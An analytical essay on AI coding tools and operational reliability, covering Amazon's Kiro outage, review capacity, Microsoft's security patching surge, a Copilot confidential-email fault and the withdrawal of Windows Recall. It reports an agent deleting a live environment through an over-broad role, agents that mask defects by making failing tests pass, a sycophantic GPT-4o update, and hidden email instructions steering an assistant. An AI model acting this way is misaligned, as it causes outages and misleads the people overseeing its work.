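An outage can result from both "user error" and "AI error." According to the two accounts of the Cost Explorer outage, taken together, the engineer's role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro deleted it. Either a narrower role or a safer action by Kiro would have prevented the outage.

Amazon's best point is that the same thing could happen "with any developer tool or manual action". That is true, and it is a good reason to repair the permissions first, because a narrow role protects the service from mistakes by both engineers and agents. But engineers and agents may make these mistakes at different rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer with too broad a role wrongly deletes something important once in 100,000 actions, and an agent does so once in 10,000. The same faulty role then causes ten times as many outages per action when an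 agent has it, and the agent probably takes more actions.

How a firm labels an incident also affects what it learns. Amazon told the Financial Times it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. If the company files every incident in which an agent used an engineer's permissions under user error, that evidence would be hard to find. It would be better to record separately who granted the access, what chose the action and who approved it. For the March incident, Amazon would then record an outdated wiki, a tool that relied on it, an engineer who trusted the tool, and a system that let the result spread. A firm could then work on whichever of these problems occurred most often.

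Amazon is still right, in one sense, to hold a person responsible. Nobody can discipline Kiro or ask it to justify itself to the board, and a company that blamed outages on its tools might stop asking who had given them so much power. But that person may not be the engineer at the keyboard. Whoever designed the roles, or decided that agents should inherit them, had more influence over the outcome.

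### Do more changes mean more outages?

Critics of AI coding can accept Amazon's account of every one of these incidents and still expect more outages. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI tools multiply the changes that engineers make.
2. Review does not keep pace.
3. The share of changes that fail does not fall enough to make up for the extra volume.

If AI tools increase the number of changes and the failure rate stays the same, outages become more frequent. For example, a hypothetical firm that makes 1,000 changes a week, of which 0.5% cause a failure, has five failures a week. If AI tools triple the changes to 3,000, it has 15. To get back to five, it would have to cut the failure rate by two thirds, to about 0.17%. A tool that only matched the human error rate, which Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told Tech Brew is "the bar for AI code", would therefore triple the failures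 in this example.

The evidence for the first premise is strong if the premise is about how many changes are written. Spotify's monthly merged changes, those accepted into its shared code, more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). But a change can cause an outage only if it reaches the live service, and many firms release less of the new code than they write. CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing software, analysed more than 22 million automated test runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that activity on feature branches, where developers work on code before merging it, had risen 40% since the first quarter, but most teams were not delivering any faster.

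A 2024 survey by DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, found that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in delivery throughput. In DORA's 2025 survey of about 5,000 people, adoption was associated with higher throughput. Both surveys rely on what respondents said about their own teams, and neither can show that AI caused the difference.

The second premise treats two problems as one. Reviewers can fall behind, or they can keep up by reading less carefully, and only the second lets more faults through. If the firm with 3,000 changes has reviewers for 1,000 and insists on proper review, 2,000 changes wait in a queue and the failures stay at five. Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, reproduced this queue in a computer simulation of a team of eight developers. AI-generated code increased the number of changes. The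 time from finished code to release fell by 13% when reviewers had time to spare, but otherwise it rose, and the rise was sharp once they were fully occupied.

There are plenty of signs that reviewers are under pressure, but less evidence that they have stopped reviewing. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report by the toolmaker JetBrains in which teams complained of strain on reviews and worried about reliability. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", but this is one person's account. In one collection of 456,535 code changes proposed by AI agents, reviewers accepted between 35% and 64%, depending on the agent, compared with 76.8% of proposals from people. Reviewers who had stopped reading would not have rejected so many. The more likely danger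 is that a manager with 2,000 changes in the queue starts granting exemptions.

The third premise has the most research behind it, and the results conflict. Some of the studies measure the code itself:

- GitHub, which sells an AI coding assistant, ran a randomised trial with 202 developers in 2024. Code written with AI scored 2.94% higher for reliability and 3.62% higher for readability, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026).
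- *Echoes of AI* (2025), another randomised trial, had developers extend code that others had written with or without AI. It found no reliable difference in how efficiently they could do so.
- CodeRabbit, which sells code review, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-authored code.

The two companies with products to sell each reported findings that favor those products, though the findings could still be right. But none of these studies counted outages. DORA's 2024 survey suggests this omission matters, because it associated AI adoption with 3.4% higher code quality but 7.2% lower delivery stability. Better individual functions can still combine into a less stable service, perhaps because engineers release larger batches of changes at once. The 2025 survey again found lower stability where AI adoption was higher.

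A study by Gunawan and colleagues, which Alenezi summarises, offers contrary evidence and comes closest to counting failures in a real team. After the team adopted AI, the share of its releases that failed fell from 14.3% to 8.7%, but its releases rose from 2.1 to 3.4 a week. Multiplying the two gives about 0.30 failures a week both before and after. The team also recovered faster, in 2.8 hours instead of 4.2, which cuts the expected time spent on failures by about a third. The study covers only one team and 42 changes over two sprints, so one more failure would have noticeably changed the result.

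In Alenezi's simulation, AI-generated code raised a weak team's failure rate by 7.9 percentage points and a strong team's by 1.5. The strong team's increase was proportionally larger, at 84% against 34%, because its initial failure rate was so low. Agents that helped run the service shortened recovery by 29% to 38%, but they could also hide defects by fixing a failing test without fixing the underlying fault. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and most of the studies that informed it measured tools from 2025 or earlier.

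Newer figures suggest that the third premise may be weakening. CircleCI found that by August 2026 the share of successful test runs on main branches, which hold the shared code, had recovered from a five-year low. Developers were also fixing broken main branches sooner. Tools for finding faults are improving too. In December AWS described a technique that combines AI with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to check code, to catch "one-in-a-million bugs" (Brooker, 2026, *Project C2*). This might have helped with a latent defect like the one behind Microsoft's November outage, but it would not have stopped an agent from using a badly configured role to delete an environment.

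So the argument is plausible for a firm that releases everything its tools write, and weaker for one that holds changes back or repairs them quickly. Spotify's experience supports this reading. Its head of technology, Tyson Singer, wrote that the pace of change, not "AI slop" (poor AI output), had tested the company's reliability (Singer, in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*). Spotify responded by changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. Amazon could test the argument by publishing how many changes it released each month, how many involved AI and how many of each kind failed.

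### Which changes need a second person

Reviewing changes takes engineers' time, and senior engineers, whose sign-off may be required, have the least to spare. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, 3,000 changes a week need 1,000 hours, or 25 full-time reviewers. Senior engineers already spend time correcting AI's mistakes. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30% of them said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers. A more recent Atlassian survey found that engineering leaders spent more time than developers managing and correcting AI output, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

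Amazon's reset avoided most of this review work by requiring review based on which system a change affects instead of who wrote it. If one change in ten touches a critical system, the hypothetical firm needs 100 hours of review a week, which two or three people can manage. The other 2,700 changes can rely on automated tests and rollback, provided their failures stay small. Somebody has to keep the list of critical systems up to date, because a minor service can become critical when another team starts to depend on it.

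Basing extra approval on the system being changed also avoids having to decide what counts as an AI-assisted change. The rule the Financial Times reported might well not have covered the one incident Amazon acknowledges, in which the engineer acted on a tool's bad advice and no AI-written code was involved. A reviewer might not have known that the engineer had consulted a tool. Under the reset, the engineer would have needed additional approvals to change any critical system, wherever the idea came from.

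Two-person review depends on the second person paying attention, and the December engineers were able to act without one. Permissions are more dependable. A firm can give each agent its own role, narrower than the engineer's, that lets it read logs and change test copies but not delete anything live. The agent would then have to hand any live deletion to an engineer, and the deployment tool could block it until a colleague approved. This would slow some repairs, so the firm would need an emergency route, but the agent should not decide what counts as an emergency.

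## Security as a reason to wait and a reason to hurry

Engineers most need an emergency route when attackers are already using a flaw. A security engineer might want to hold the email assistant back until hidden instructions stop working, and on the same afternoon ask colleagues to install a patch that nobody has finished testing. Both requests make sense. Delaying a new feature mostly costs sales, and releasing it gives attackers something new to attack. Delaying a patch gives them more time to use a flaw that is already in customers' systems.

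### The Review Board and the Secure Future Initiative

In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into Exchange Online and stole about 60,000 emails from the US State Department, according to CIO Dive. They also got into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's account (Fortune, 2024). The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts, investigated and published its findings in April 2024.

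The Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). It listed avoidable errors and also blamed management decisions that gave security investment and rigorous risk management too low a priority.

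The Board suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider telling teams to "deprioritize feature developments" across the company's cloud and products until security had substantially improved, so that features would not compete with security for resources, as quoted by Duo. This resembles an error budget freeze, with security as the measure instead of downtime. But the Board could only advise, because it had no regulatory or enforcement powers, according to CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach*.

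Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded in May 2024 with a memo to all staff, *Prioritizing security above all else*, which cited the Board's findings. He told employees to "Do security" if they had to choose between it and another priority, which would sometimes mean putting it ahead of new features, according to CRN's *Nadella To Microsoft*. The same month, Charlie Bell, then head of Microsoft's security division, announced that part of the senior leadership team's pay would depend on progress against the company's security plans. The link to pay is less direct for everyone else. Security became a "Core Priority" on which Microsoft evaluates each employee, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*, and a poor evaluation can presumably reduce a bonus.

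The pay rule gives executives a reason to back a security engineer who wants to delay a feature, but the strength of that reason depends on what the company measures. If a bonus depends on completing planned security work, an executive could finish that work, release a risky feature the same week and still collect the full bonus.

Microsoft organises the planned work under its Secure Future Initiative. By the second progress report, the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on it for 11 months, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative*. Joyce (2024), writing as a member of the Board in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, said he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its foundations. A critic in Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* objected that Microsoft had kept developing its main software platforms during the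 initiative, whereas it had halted their development for an earlier security campaign 22 years before.

The *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), Microsoft's fourth and latest, states that three objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. Phishing-resistant sign-in methods now protect 99.97% of the company's user-device pairs. Microsoft had also removed public access from more than 732,000 resources and retired 1.4 million unused apps, according to its *Securing our future* (2026).

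These repairs are useful, because removing an app also removes a way for attackers to break in. But the figures measure protections in place, and a firm could reach every target without delaying a feature. Microsoft also cites a group of deputy chief information security officers and a central register of risks. These make it clearer who is responsible for a risk, but that deputy may still lack the power to stop the release that creates it.

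### Confidential emails in Copilot

On 21 January 2026, customers first reported that Copilot Chat was drawing on emails it should have ignored. Organisations can label emails "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy to keep them out of Copilot's answers, but the policy failed for emails in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February, and a fix had begun reaching customers by 10 February, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

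Microsoft said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, because the user had written the emails. It also said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", though Copilot had not behaved as intended. The full statement is in Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*.

The first point matters because it means this was not a leak to strangers. The second is hard to reconcile with the failure of a policy meant to keep those emails out of Copilot. A law firm might use the label because it has promised a client that no AI system will process the client's letters. Summarizing a letter would break that promise even if only the lawyer who wrote it saw the summary. The lawyer might also paste the summary into a message to someone else without noticing where it came from.

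Office365ITPros asked how Microsoft had tested the rule, because every confidential email someone sends normally ends up in Sent Items. The criticism is fair because a test of the rule, unlike a test of summaries, has one right answer. An engineer could label an email, send it, ask Copilot about it and check whether the answer included the email's contents.

Neowin suggested that Microsoft sped up the fix only after the press noticed. The dates give limited support for this, because the fix was already rolling out three days before Office365ITPros published its article. The dates do show that at least some customers waited about three weeks for the fix after the first reports. Microsoft released it in stages, so the customers who received it last were exposed the longest.

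The Copilot fault involved emails that the user was allowed to read. An assistant can do more damage when the permissions themselves are wrong. Suppose someone in the personnel department saves a salary spreadsheet in a folder that all 5,000 employees can open. Without an assistant, employees have to come across the folder and open the file, and perhaps one does so in a month. An assistant that searches everything employees may read can show the salaries to anyone who asks what managers earn. If one employee in 100 asks something like that, 50 people see the salaries, and some of them won't realise that they shouldn't have.

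An AI assistant can find files that an employee should not have permission to open. The permissions were wrong before the assistant arrived, but the files were hard to find. An attacker who steals the employee's password can use the same search. An attacker who hides instructions in an email may also be able to use it, because the assistant works with the permissions of the employee who reads the email. The assistant can also combine facts from several documents that would each reveal little alone.

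Customers can reduce this risk by cleaning up permissions first. In its guidance on Microsoft 365 Copilot, NHS England tells health organisations to restrict personal data to those who need it, and says that Copilot agents should not access patient record systems. Microsoft also offers a setting that hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot. But an administrator has to know which sites hold sensitive files, and everyone has often forgotten the dangerous ones. This gives the security engineer a good reason to keep the email assistant off by default until each customer has checked its permissions.

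### More flaws and less time to test

A year ago, Microsoft fixed about 100 security flaws in a typical month. In October 2026 it fixed 1,413 (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*), more than in all of 2020, until then the record year. Microsoft credited large language models with finding so many (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed another 1,093 in November, which brought the year's total above 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*).

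AI models can read far more source code than human auditors have time for, and they can check how small weaknesses combine. Microsoft built a system that examines a cloud service's code together with its accounts, network and live state. Its security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings. Many of the flaws have probably been in the code for years, so finding more of them doesn't mean the software got worse.

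Attackers can use similar models. Once a patch is public, they can also compare the old code with the new to work out what the flaw was. A customer who takes a week to install the patch spends that week with a flaw that attackers know how to find.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit on 18 November that a fix for a critical bank system used to get a week of testing, but attackers now exploit flaws so quickly that a patch has to go "instantly from being available to being patched in production". Three critical patches for open-source software had arrived that day alone. *Satya Nadella at DealBook* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he expected more outages as a result. *Microsoft CEO warns AI tools are forcing companies to deploy emergency patches* (Udinmwen, 2026) also quotes him as saying that there is "a lot of stuff in our critical infrastructure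 that's unpatchable".

Nadella is right about the most dangerous flaws, but they are a small minority. About 95,000 flaws had received official identifiers by early November 2026, and the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used had grown by only 217. The security firm VulnCheck counts more broadly and found 1,363 exploited flaws among 100,000, or about 1.4%, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Both counts miss undetected attacks, and they might be higher if firms patched more slowly. Even so, most patches can probably wait for a test, although it is hard to know on the first day which ones can't.

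Patching is a lot of work even for a rich company. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. A smaller bank may have to choose between installing patches untested and leaving them in a queue.

### Did patching cause the November outages?

Several US officials blamed patching for at least some of a series of outages in mid-November. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption in the way the system works". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that firms were patching "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). He also told a House committee that nothing so far indicated that the outages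 were related. Both statements can be true, because companies under the same pressure can make separate mistakes.

A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that badly installed patches were linked to the outages at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the banks. Forlini also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same. The table lists these explanations alongside what is known about each outage.

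| Outage | Effect | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Online, 12 November | Most users lost their email, some for almost a day | A latent defect; Nadella saw no direct link to rushed patches |
| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | More than 12,000 cancelled flights | A router problem in Arkansas |
| United Airlines, a few days later | Several apps for pilots offline for 30 minutes | A technical issue |
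| NSA internal network, 17 November | Disruption to classified communications | A badly installed patch, according to Warner's office |
| Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase, the same week | Disruption to banking services | Badly installed patches, according to Warner's office |

The officials' view has decent support for the banks and the NSA, though the evidence is what people told Congress and reporters, not published post-incident reports. It has little support for the aviation outages, and it doesn't fit Microsoft's outage, although an earlier fix had introduced the defect. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also separated that outage from the patching problem, which he warned would last for months, according to IANS's *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft* (2026). Nadella accepted part of the blame, telling CNBC that Microsoft should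 have tested more and built "bulkheads" to keep the failure from spreading worldwide.

People who work on patching disagree about whether rushed patches are a mistake. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, called the outages "a failure of implementation", because the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance thinks the disruption is a necessary phase, and compared it to closing a cracked bridge for repair rather than letting it collapse. He expects the number of flaws to peak, then fall.

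Steinhauer's forecast depends on whether AI is finding a limited stock of old flaws. If it is, safer software might be worth a few bad months. If better models keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, or AI coding tools keep adding new ones, firms will need a permanent way to handle urgent patches. Nadella said he had no view yet on how long this would last. Microsoft's count fell from October to November, but one month's decline does not establish a trend.

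### What a day's delay costs

Suppose a bank learns of a flaw in its mail gateway, and a patch is ready. The security team wants to install it now, and the reliability team wants a day to test it. The figures here are invented. If the bank waits, there is a 1% chance that an attacker gets in that day and does $50 million of damage, which is an expected loss of $500,000. If the bank installs the patch untested, there is a 4% chance that the gateway fails and costs the bank $5 million, which is an expected loss of $200,000. The bank should therefore install the patch now.

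This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of testing, because a tested patch can fail too. If a day of tests lowers the chance of failure from 4% to 1%, it cuts the expected loss from failure by $150,000. So the bank should test only if the chance of an attack that day is below 0.3%, since 0.003 × $50 million is also $150,000. The table shows how the answer changes with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Expected loss from a day's delay | Expected saving from a day's testing | Better choice |
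|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1% × $50 million = $500,000 | 3% × $5 million = $150,000 | Install now |
| No sign that attackers know of the flaw | 0.1% × $50 million = $50,000 | 3% × $5 million = $150,000 | Test |
| A gateway failure would also stop payments | 1% × $50 million = $500,000 | 3% × $30 million = $900,000 | Test |
| No sign of attackers, and engineers can undo the patch in minutes | 0.1% × $50 million = $50,000 | 3% × $0.5 million = $15,000 | Install now |

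Fast rollback strengthens the case for hurrying, because it limits the harm from a failed patch. A reliability team that invests in rollback will therefore have fewer reasons to object to urgent patches. The amount of damage an attack would cause matters just as much, and it is probably the hardest figure to estimate.

A longer delay is harder to defend. If the chance of an attack is 1% a day, the chance of at least one in a week is about 6.8%, and the expected loss is about $3.4 million. Perfect testing could save at most $200,000. With these figures, the old week of testing is too long, as Nadella argued.

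But the number of patches strengthens the reliability team's case. If each patch independently has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage is about 10% for 100 patches and 76% for 1,413. The real calculation is more complicated, because no bank runs every Microsoft product and many fixes arrive in a single update. Still, a team that installed every patch untested because each one looked safe enough would soon cause an outage.

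### Who should decide

The security team knows more about the chance of an attack, and the reliability team knows more about the chance that the patch will fail. Each also has a reason to overstate the risk it handles, because its members will have to answer for any attack or failure that occurs. If either team decided alone, it would give too little weight to the loss the other is trying to prevent.

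Nadella's instruction to "do security" was a sensible rule for choosing between security and a new feature, but it doesn't settle whether to release a security fix quickly or wait. A hospital that can't reach its email has also suffered a serious loss, and many security professionals count availability as part of security. Thurgood's error budget policy favours the security team by exempting security fixes from a freeze. That was reasonable when there were fewer fixes, but if a service receives dozens a month, a freeze that exempts them all no longer stops most changes.

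A better choice is the executive who owns the service and answers for both break-ins and outages. The two teams would give that person written estimates and a list of the systems that depend on the one being patched, which is what Shah says approvers lack. If nobody decides within an hour, a written default should apply. For example, the firm could install a patch immediately if attackers are already using the flaw or could reach it from the internet, and test every other patch before installing it.

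The weakness of this default is that a flaw gets onto a list of exploited flaws only after an attack. It helps to consider exposure to the internet as well. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs that 44% of this year's exploited flaws were in network edge devices and in tools for IT management or remote access, so a firm can give those systems priority before any attack. Written estimates also let the firm check its judgement later. If the reliability team gives 100 patches a 4% chance of failure each and only one fails, it has probably been too pessimistic.

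Staged rollout can narrow the disagreement. Suppose the bank installs the untested patch on 5% of its gateways, watches for two hours and then installs it everywhere. If the attacker needs only one unpatched gateway, two hours of exposure cost a twelfth of $500,000, or about $42,000. Suppose also that the first stage reveals three quarters of the possible failures while they affect only 5% of the gateways. The expected cost of those failures is 3% × $250,000, or $7,500, and the expected cost of the rest is 1% × $5 million, or $50,000. The total is about $99,000, roughly half the expected loss from installing the patch everywhere at once.

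The two teams would still have to agree on how long the first stage should last. A two-hour stage would exceed Microsoft's one-hour target for urgent security patches. Longer stages can still miss latent defects, as they did at Google and Microsoft. Once the first servers have a public patch, attackers can study it while the other servers remain unpatched. If an attack succeeds during that time, rollback can restore the service but can't recover stolen emails.

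Sometimes a firm can protect customers without rushing the patch. Microsoft sells what it calls virtual patching, which temporarily blocks attacks on the flaw while engineers test the permanent repair. Microsoft's *The patch window is closing. Put time back on the defender’s side* (2026) presents it as a way to give defenders more time, but the post advertises the product. A virtual patch could itself cause an outage if it blocks legitimate traffic.

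The choice is simpler with an assistant, because people can usually manage without it for a few days. Microsoft could have cut off Copilot's access to Sent Items and Drafts for every customer as soon as it confirmed the fault. Copilot would have given worse answers for a while, but people could still have sent and read their email, and the engineers would have had time to test the fix.

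## Withdrawing a feature after it is announced or released

A withdrawal means pausing, removing or making optional a feature that a firm has announced or released. Switching off part of Copilot during a repair would be an example. Reviewers usually veto releases in private, but a withdrawal is harder to hide because the firm has already promised the feature or given it to customers. Withdrawals are therefore some of the best public evidence of what a firm's release gates let through.

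### Five forms of withdrawal

The table applies each form to the hypothetical email assistant.

| Form | What the firm does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Moves the launch date after announcing it | Customers may already have bought something because of the announcement |
| Pause | Switches the assistant off and says it will return | The firm may not say when |
| Switch to opt-in | Leaves it off until a user turns it on | The fault remains for everyone who does |
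| Removal | Takes it out with no plan to restore it | Customers lose whatever they had built on it |
| Rollback to an earlier model | Keeps it running on the previous model | The previous model's faults return |

Apple postponed its upgraded Siri after announcing it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after releasing it in April 2025. Users found that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began restoring the old one three days after the update.

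Firms don't always make clear whether a withdrawal is temporary or permanent. When Microsoft withdraws a planned Copilot feature, it often writes that it has decided "not to move forward with this change at this time". An administrator who has already written training material for the feature can't tell from this whether it will arrive a month later or never.

### How a product recall differs

A carmaker in the United States that learns of a safety defect must notify the federal regulator and the owners, and either repair the car for free, replace it or buy it back. If the company refuses, the regulator can order a recall. These rules also cover software. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autopilot driver-assistance system and fixed them with an over-the-air update.

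A firm that withdraws an AI feature from an office suite usually has none of these duties. It can choose whether to announce the withdrawal, and the announcement may not stay available. *Microsoft Quietly Cancels Two Teams and Outlook Features* (Law, 2026) quotes Microsoft's warning that it removes information about cancelled features from its public roadmap. Some of the dates below would be hard to establish without a separate archive that keeps old versions of the company's notices.

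No recall law gives the customer a remedy. Consumer law may help a buyer who was misled by an advertisement, but the buyer normally has to bring the claim. A data protection authority is the closest thing to a regulator. It can act if a feature mishandles personal data, but it has no general power to decide whether an assistant's summaries are accurate enough for the assistant to stay on sale.

A firm that runs a software feature on its own servers can switch it off for everybody within hours, whereas a car recall depends on owners, many of whom never bring the car in for repair.

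### Windows Recall

Windows Recall is the best-documented withdrawal of an AI feature by an incumbent. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 with Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computer with a chip for running AI models. Seventeen days earlier, the company had told its staff and the public that security came first. Recall would take a snapshot of the screen every few seconds and read the text in it, so that users could later search for anything they had seen. All of this would happen on the computer itself, and Microsoft promised not to collect the snapshots. It planned to release Recall as a preview with the first Copilot+ PCs on 18 June.

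Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had briefly worked at Microsoft, got Recall running on an ordinary PC before the launch. *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* describes how easily an attacker could take the data Recall stored. Recall saved the text from each snapshot in a plain-text database in the user's own folder. Disk encryption protects that file if a thief takes a laptop that is switched off, but once the owner signs in, Windows decrypts files for any program running on the owner's account, including malware.

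Beaumont tested this with an off-the-shelf infostealer, a type of malware that copies passwords and files and sends them to a criminal. Willison (2024) quotes the result in *1st June 2024*. Microsoft's security software detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the infostealer had already taken the Recall data. An infostealer normally gets whatever is on the computer that day. With Recall, it could also get months of messages and web pages that the user had never saved.

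TagTeam's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*, a copy of a June 2024 news story, says that an attacker could get Recall's data without an administrator's account, contrary to what early reports assumed, and that Recall did little or nothing to hide sensitive information. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool called TotalRecall that extracted the data automatically. The UK's data protection regulator also raised concerns, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft claws back Recall after privacy backlash*.

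Microsoft gave way on 7 June, announcing in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that Recall would be opt-in. Users would have to prove their presence with Windows Hello, the system for signing in by face, fingerprint or PIN, before they could search, and Windows would decrypt snapshots only after this check. Microsoft also said it had encrypted the search index, which supports Beaumont's finding that the index had been readable. It still intended to launch on 18 June. In Dark Reading's *Microsoft Modifies 'Recall' AI Feature Amid Privacy, Security Failings*, a software specialist named Moreau said that "things don't happen that fast" and doubted that Microsoft could do the work in time.

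Moreau was right. On 13 June, five days before the launch, Microsoft postponed the general preview and said Recall would go first to Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test early versions of Windows. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, answered questions that day from a House committee about the security failures the Cyber Safety Review Board had found. His appearance may have added to the pressure, but Microsoft did not mention it as a reason.

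In September, Microsoft redesigned Recall, moving the snapshots and encryption keys into an enclave, a protected area of memory that other programs can't read, even with administrator powers. Windows Central's *Anything sensitive is always encrypted* (2024) reports that Recall would also filter out passwords and card details, and that users could uninstall it. Microsoft missed an October release date, gave the new version to Insiders in November and released it generally on Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, according to a timeline by the blogger Voss. Buyers of the first Copilot+ PCs therefore waited ten months for a feature that Microsoft had used to introduce the machines.

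Some software makers still didn't trust Windows Recall. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking it (Schneier, 2025, *Signal Blocks Windows Recall*). Signal marked its window as copyright-protected video, which Recall does not capture.

Hagenah followed up in 2026 with a new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, which waits for the user to sign in and takes the data after the enclave has decrypted it. It can do this because the program that displays snapshots runs outside the enclave. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* quotes Hagenah as writing that "the vault door is titanium" but "the wall next to it is drywall". Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on 6 March, and the company closed the case on 3 April because the behaviour was within Recall's documented design.

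Microsoft has a point, because malware running on a user's account can usually see what the user sees. Microsoft also limits how long each sign-in lasts, according to PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*, and Hagenah praised the enclave itself. The redesign made theft harder, but attackers still have a reason to attempt it, because Recall can show them months of past activity, while most programs show only what is open at the time.

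Recall remains an optional part of Windows. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, reports that in October 2026 Microsoft was testing Project Pantheon, an app that keeps only what the user chooses to save. That would avoid the main objection to Recall, but users would be unable to find things they hadn't thought worth saving.

### What an earlier review should have caught

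A security team could have found a fault in Recall's first design in an afternoon by running a common infostealer on a test machine and checking what data it took. Beaumont did roughly this without access to the source code. A privacy reviewer could also have asked why Recall would be on by default, or typed a card number and searched for it in Recall the next day.

At least two Microsoft engineers knew where Recall stored its data and had shown how to open the database at the company's Build conference in May, according to The Verge Today's *Microsoft windows recall ai screenshots security privacy issues*. They may not have thought of this access as a weakness, since a developer who demonstrates a database is usually explaining how a product works.

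Microsoft does not appear to have named anyone who reviewed the May 2024 version of Recall. Its June post mentions "early internal testing", but only to describe how people liked to use the feature. For the redesign, Microsoft listed months of design review and attack testing by its own offensive security team, a separate test by an outside firm it did not name, and a Responsible AI assessment, according to CRN's *Microsoft AI PC Recall Feature Gets Security Update*.

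Without the missing names, two explanations remain possible. Security reviewers may never have examined the first design properly, perhaps because Microsoft kept Recall secret until its hardware launch. Or they may have examined it and objected, and someone overruled them or decided that disk encryption was enough. These problems would need different fixes, since in the first case Microsoft failed to ask for a proper review and in the second the reviewers' veto failed. The first explanation has slight support, because Microsoft originally planned to put Recall on every new Copilot+ PC without first getting feedback from Insiders, a step it said in June that it "typically" takes before a wider release.

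### Fewer Copilot buttons in Windows

Microsoft's retreat in 2026 was a response more to users' irritation than to danger. Users had complained for months about unreliable updates and about AI features they hadn't asked for. Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, at one point turned off replies to a post about Windows becoming an "agentic" platform, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft promises 2026 will be a better year for Windows 11* (2026). TechRepublic's *Microsoft Acknowledges Windows 11 Backlash, Plans Major Improvements in 2026* (2026) reports that in January 2026 some PCs failed to shut down after an update, cloud apps crashed, and Microsoft had to issue emergency fixes.

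On 29 January The Verge published a statement from Davuluri, who had also announced Recall's change to opt-in. Davuluri promised to address the "pain points" that customers kept raising and named performance, reliability and the overall experience of Windows, but did not single out Copilot.

By mid-March Microsoft had also paused automatic installation of its Microsoft 365 Copilot app, according to BornCity's *Restructuring at Microsoft's Copilot division; forced Copilot app installation halted* (2026). VPN Central's *Microsoft pauses automatic installation of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app* reported that customers who already had the app kept it and that Microsoft gave no date for resuming.

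Davuluri was more specific on 20 March, telling Insiders in *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026) that Microsoft would reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. Davuluri also promised broader testing on real hardware before new features reached Insiders. That promise matters more for release gates than having fewer entry points does, but outsiders can't easily check it.

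The results were modest. By 1 May, Microsoft had removed the "Ask Copilot" button from Snipping Tool and Photos, according to its *Windows quality update* (2026). In Notepad, it replaced the Copilot icon with a clearer label, "Writing Tools", but left the AI feature where it was. At the end of July, many of the other promised improvements to Windows were still limited to Insiders, and Microsoft expected to release them more widely from the autumn (*Windows quality*, 2026).

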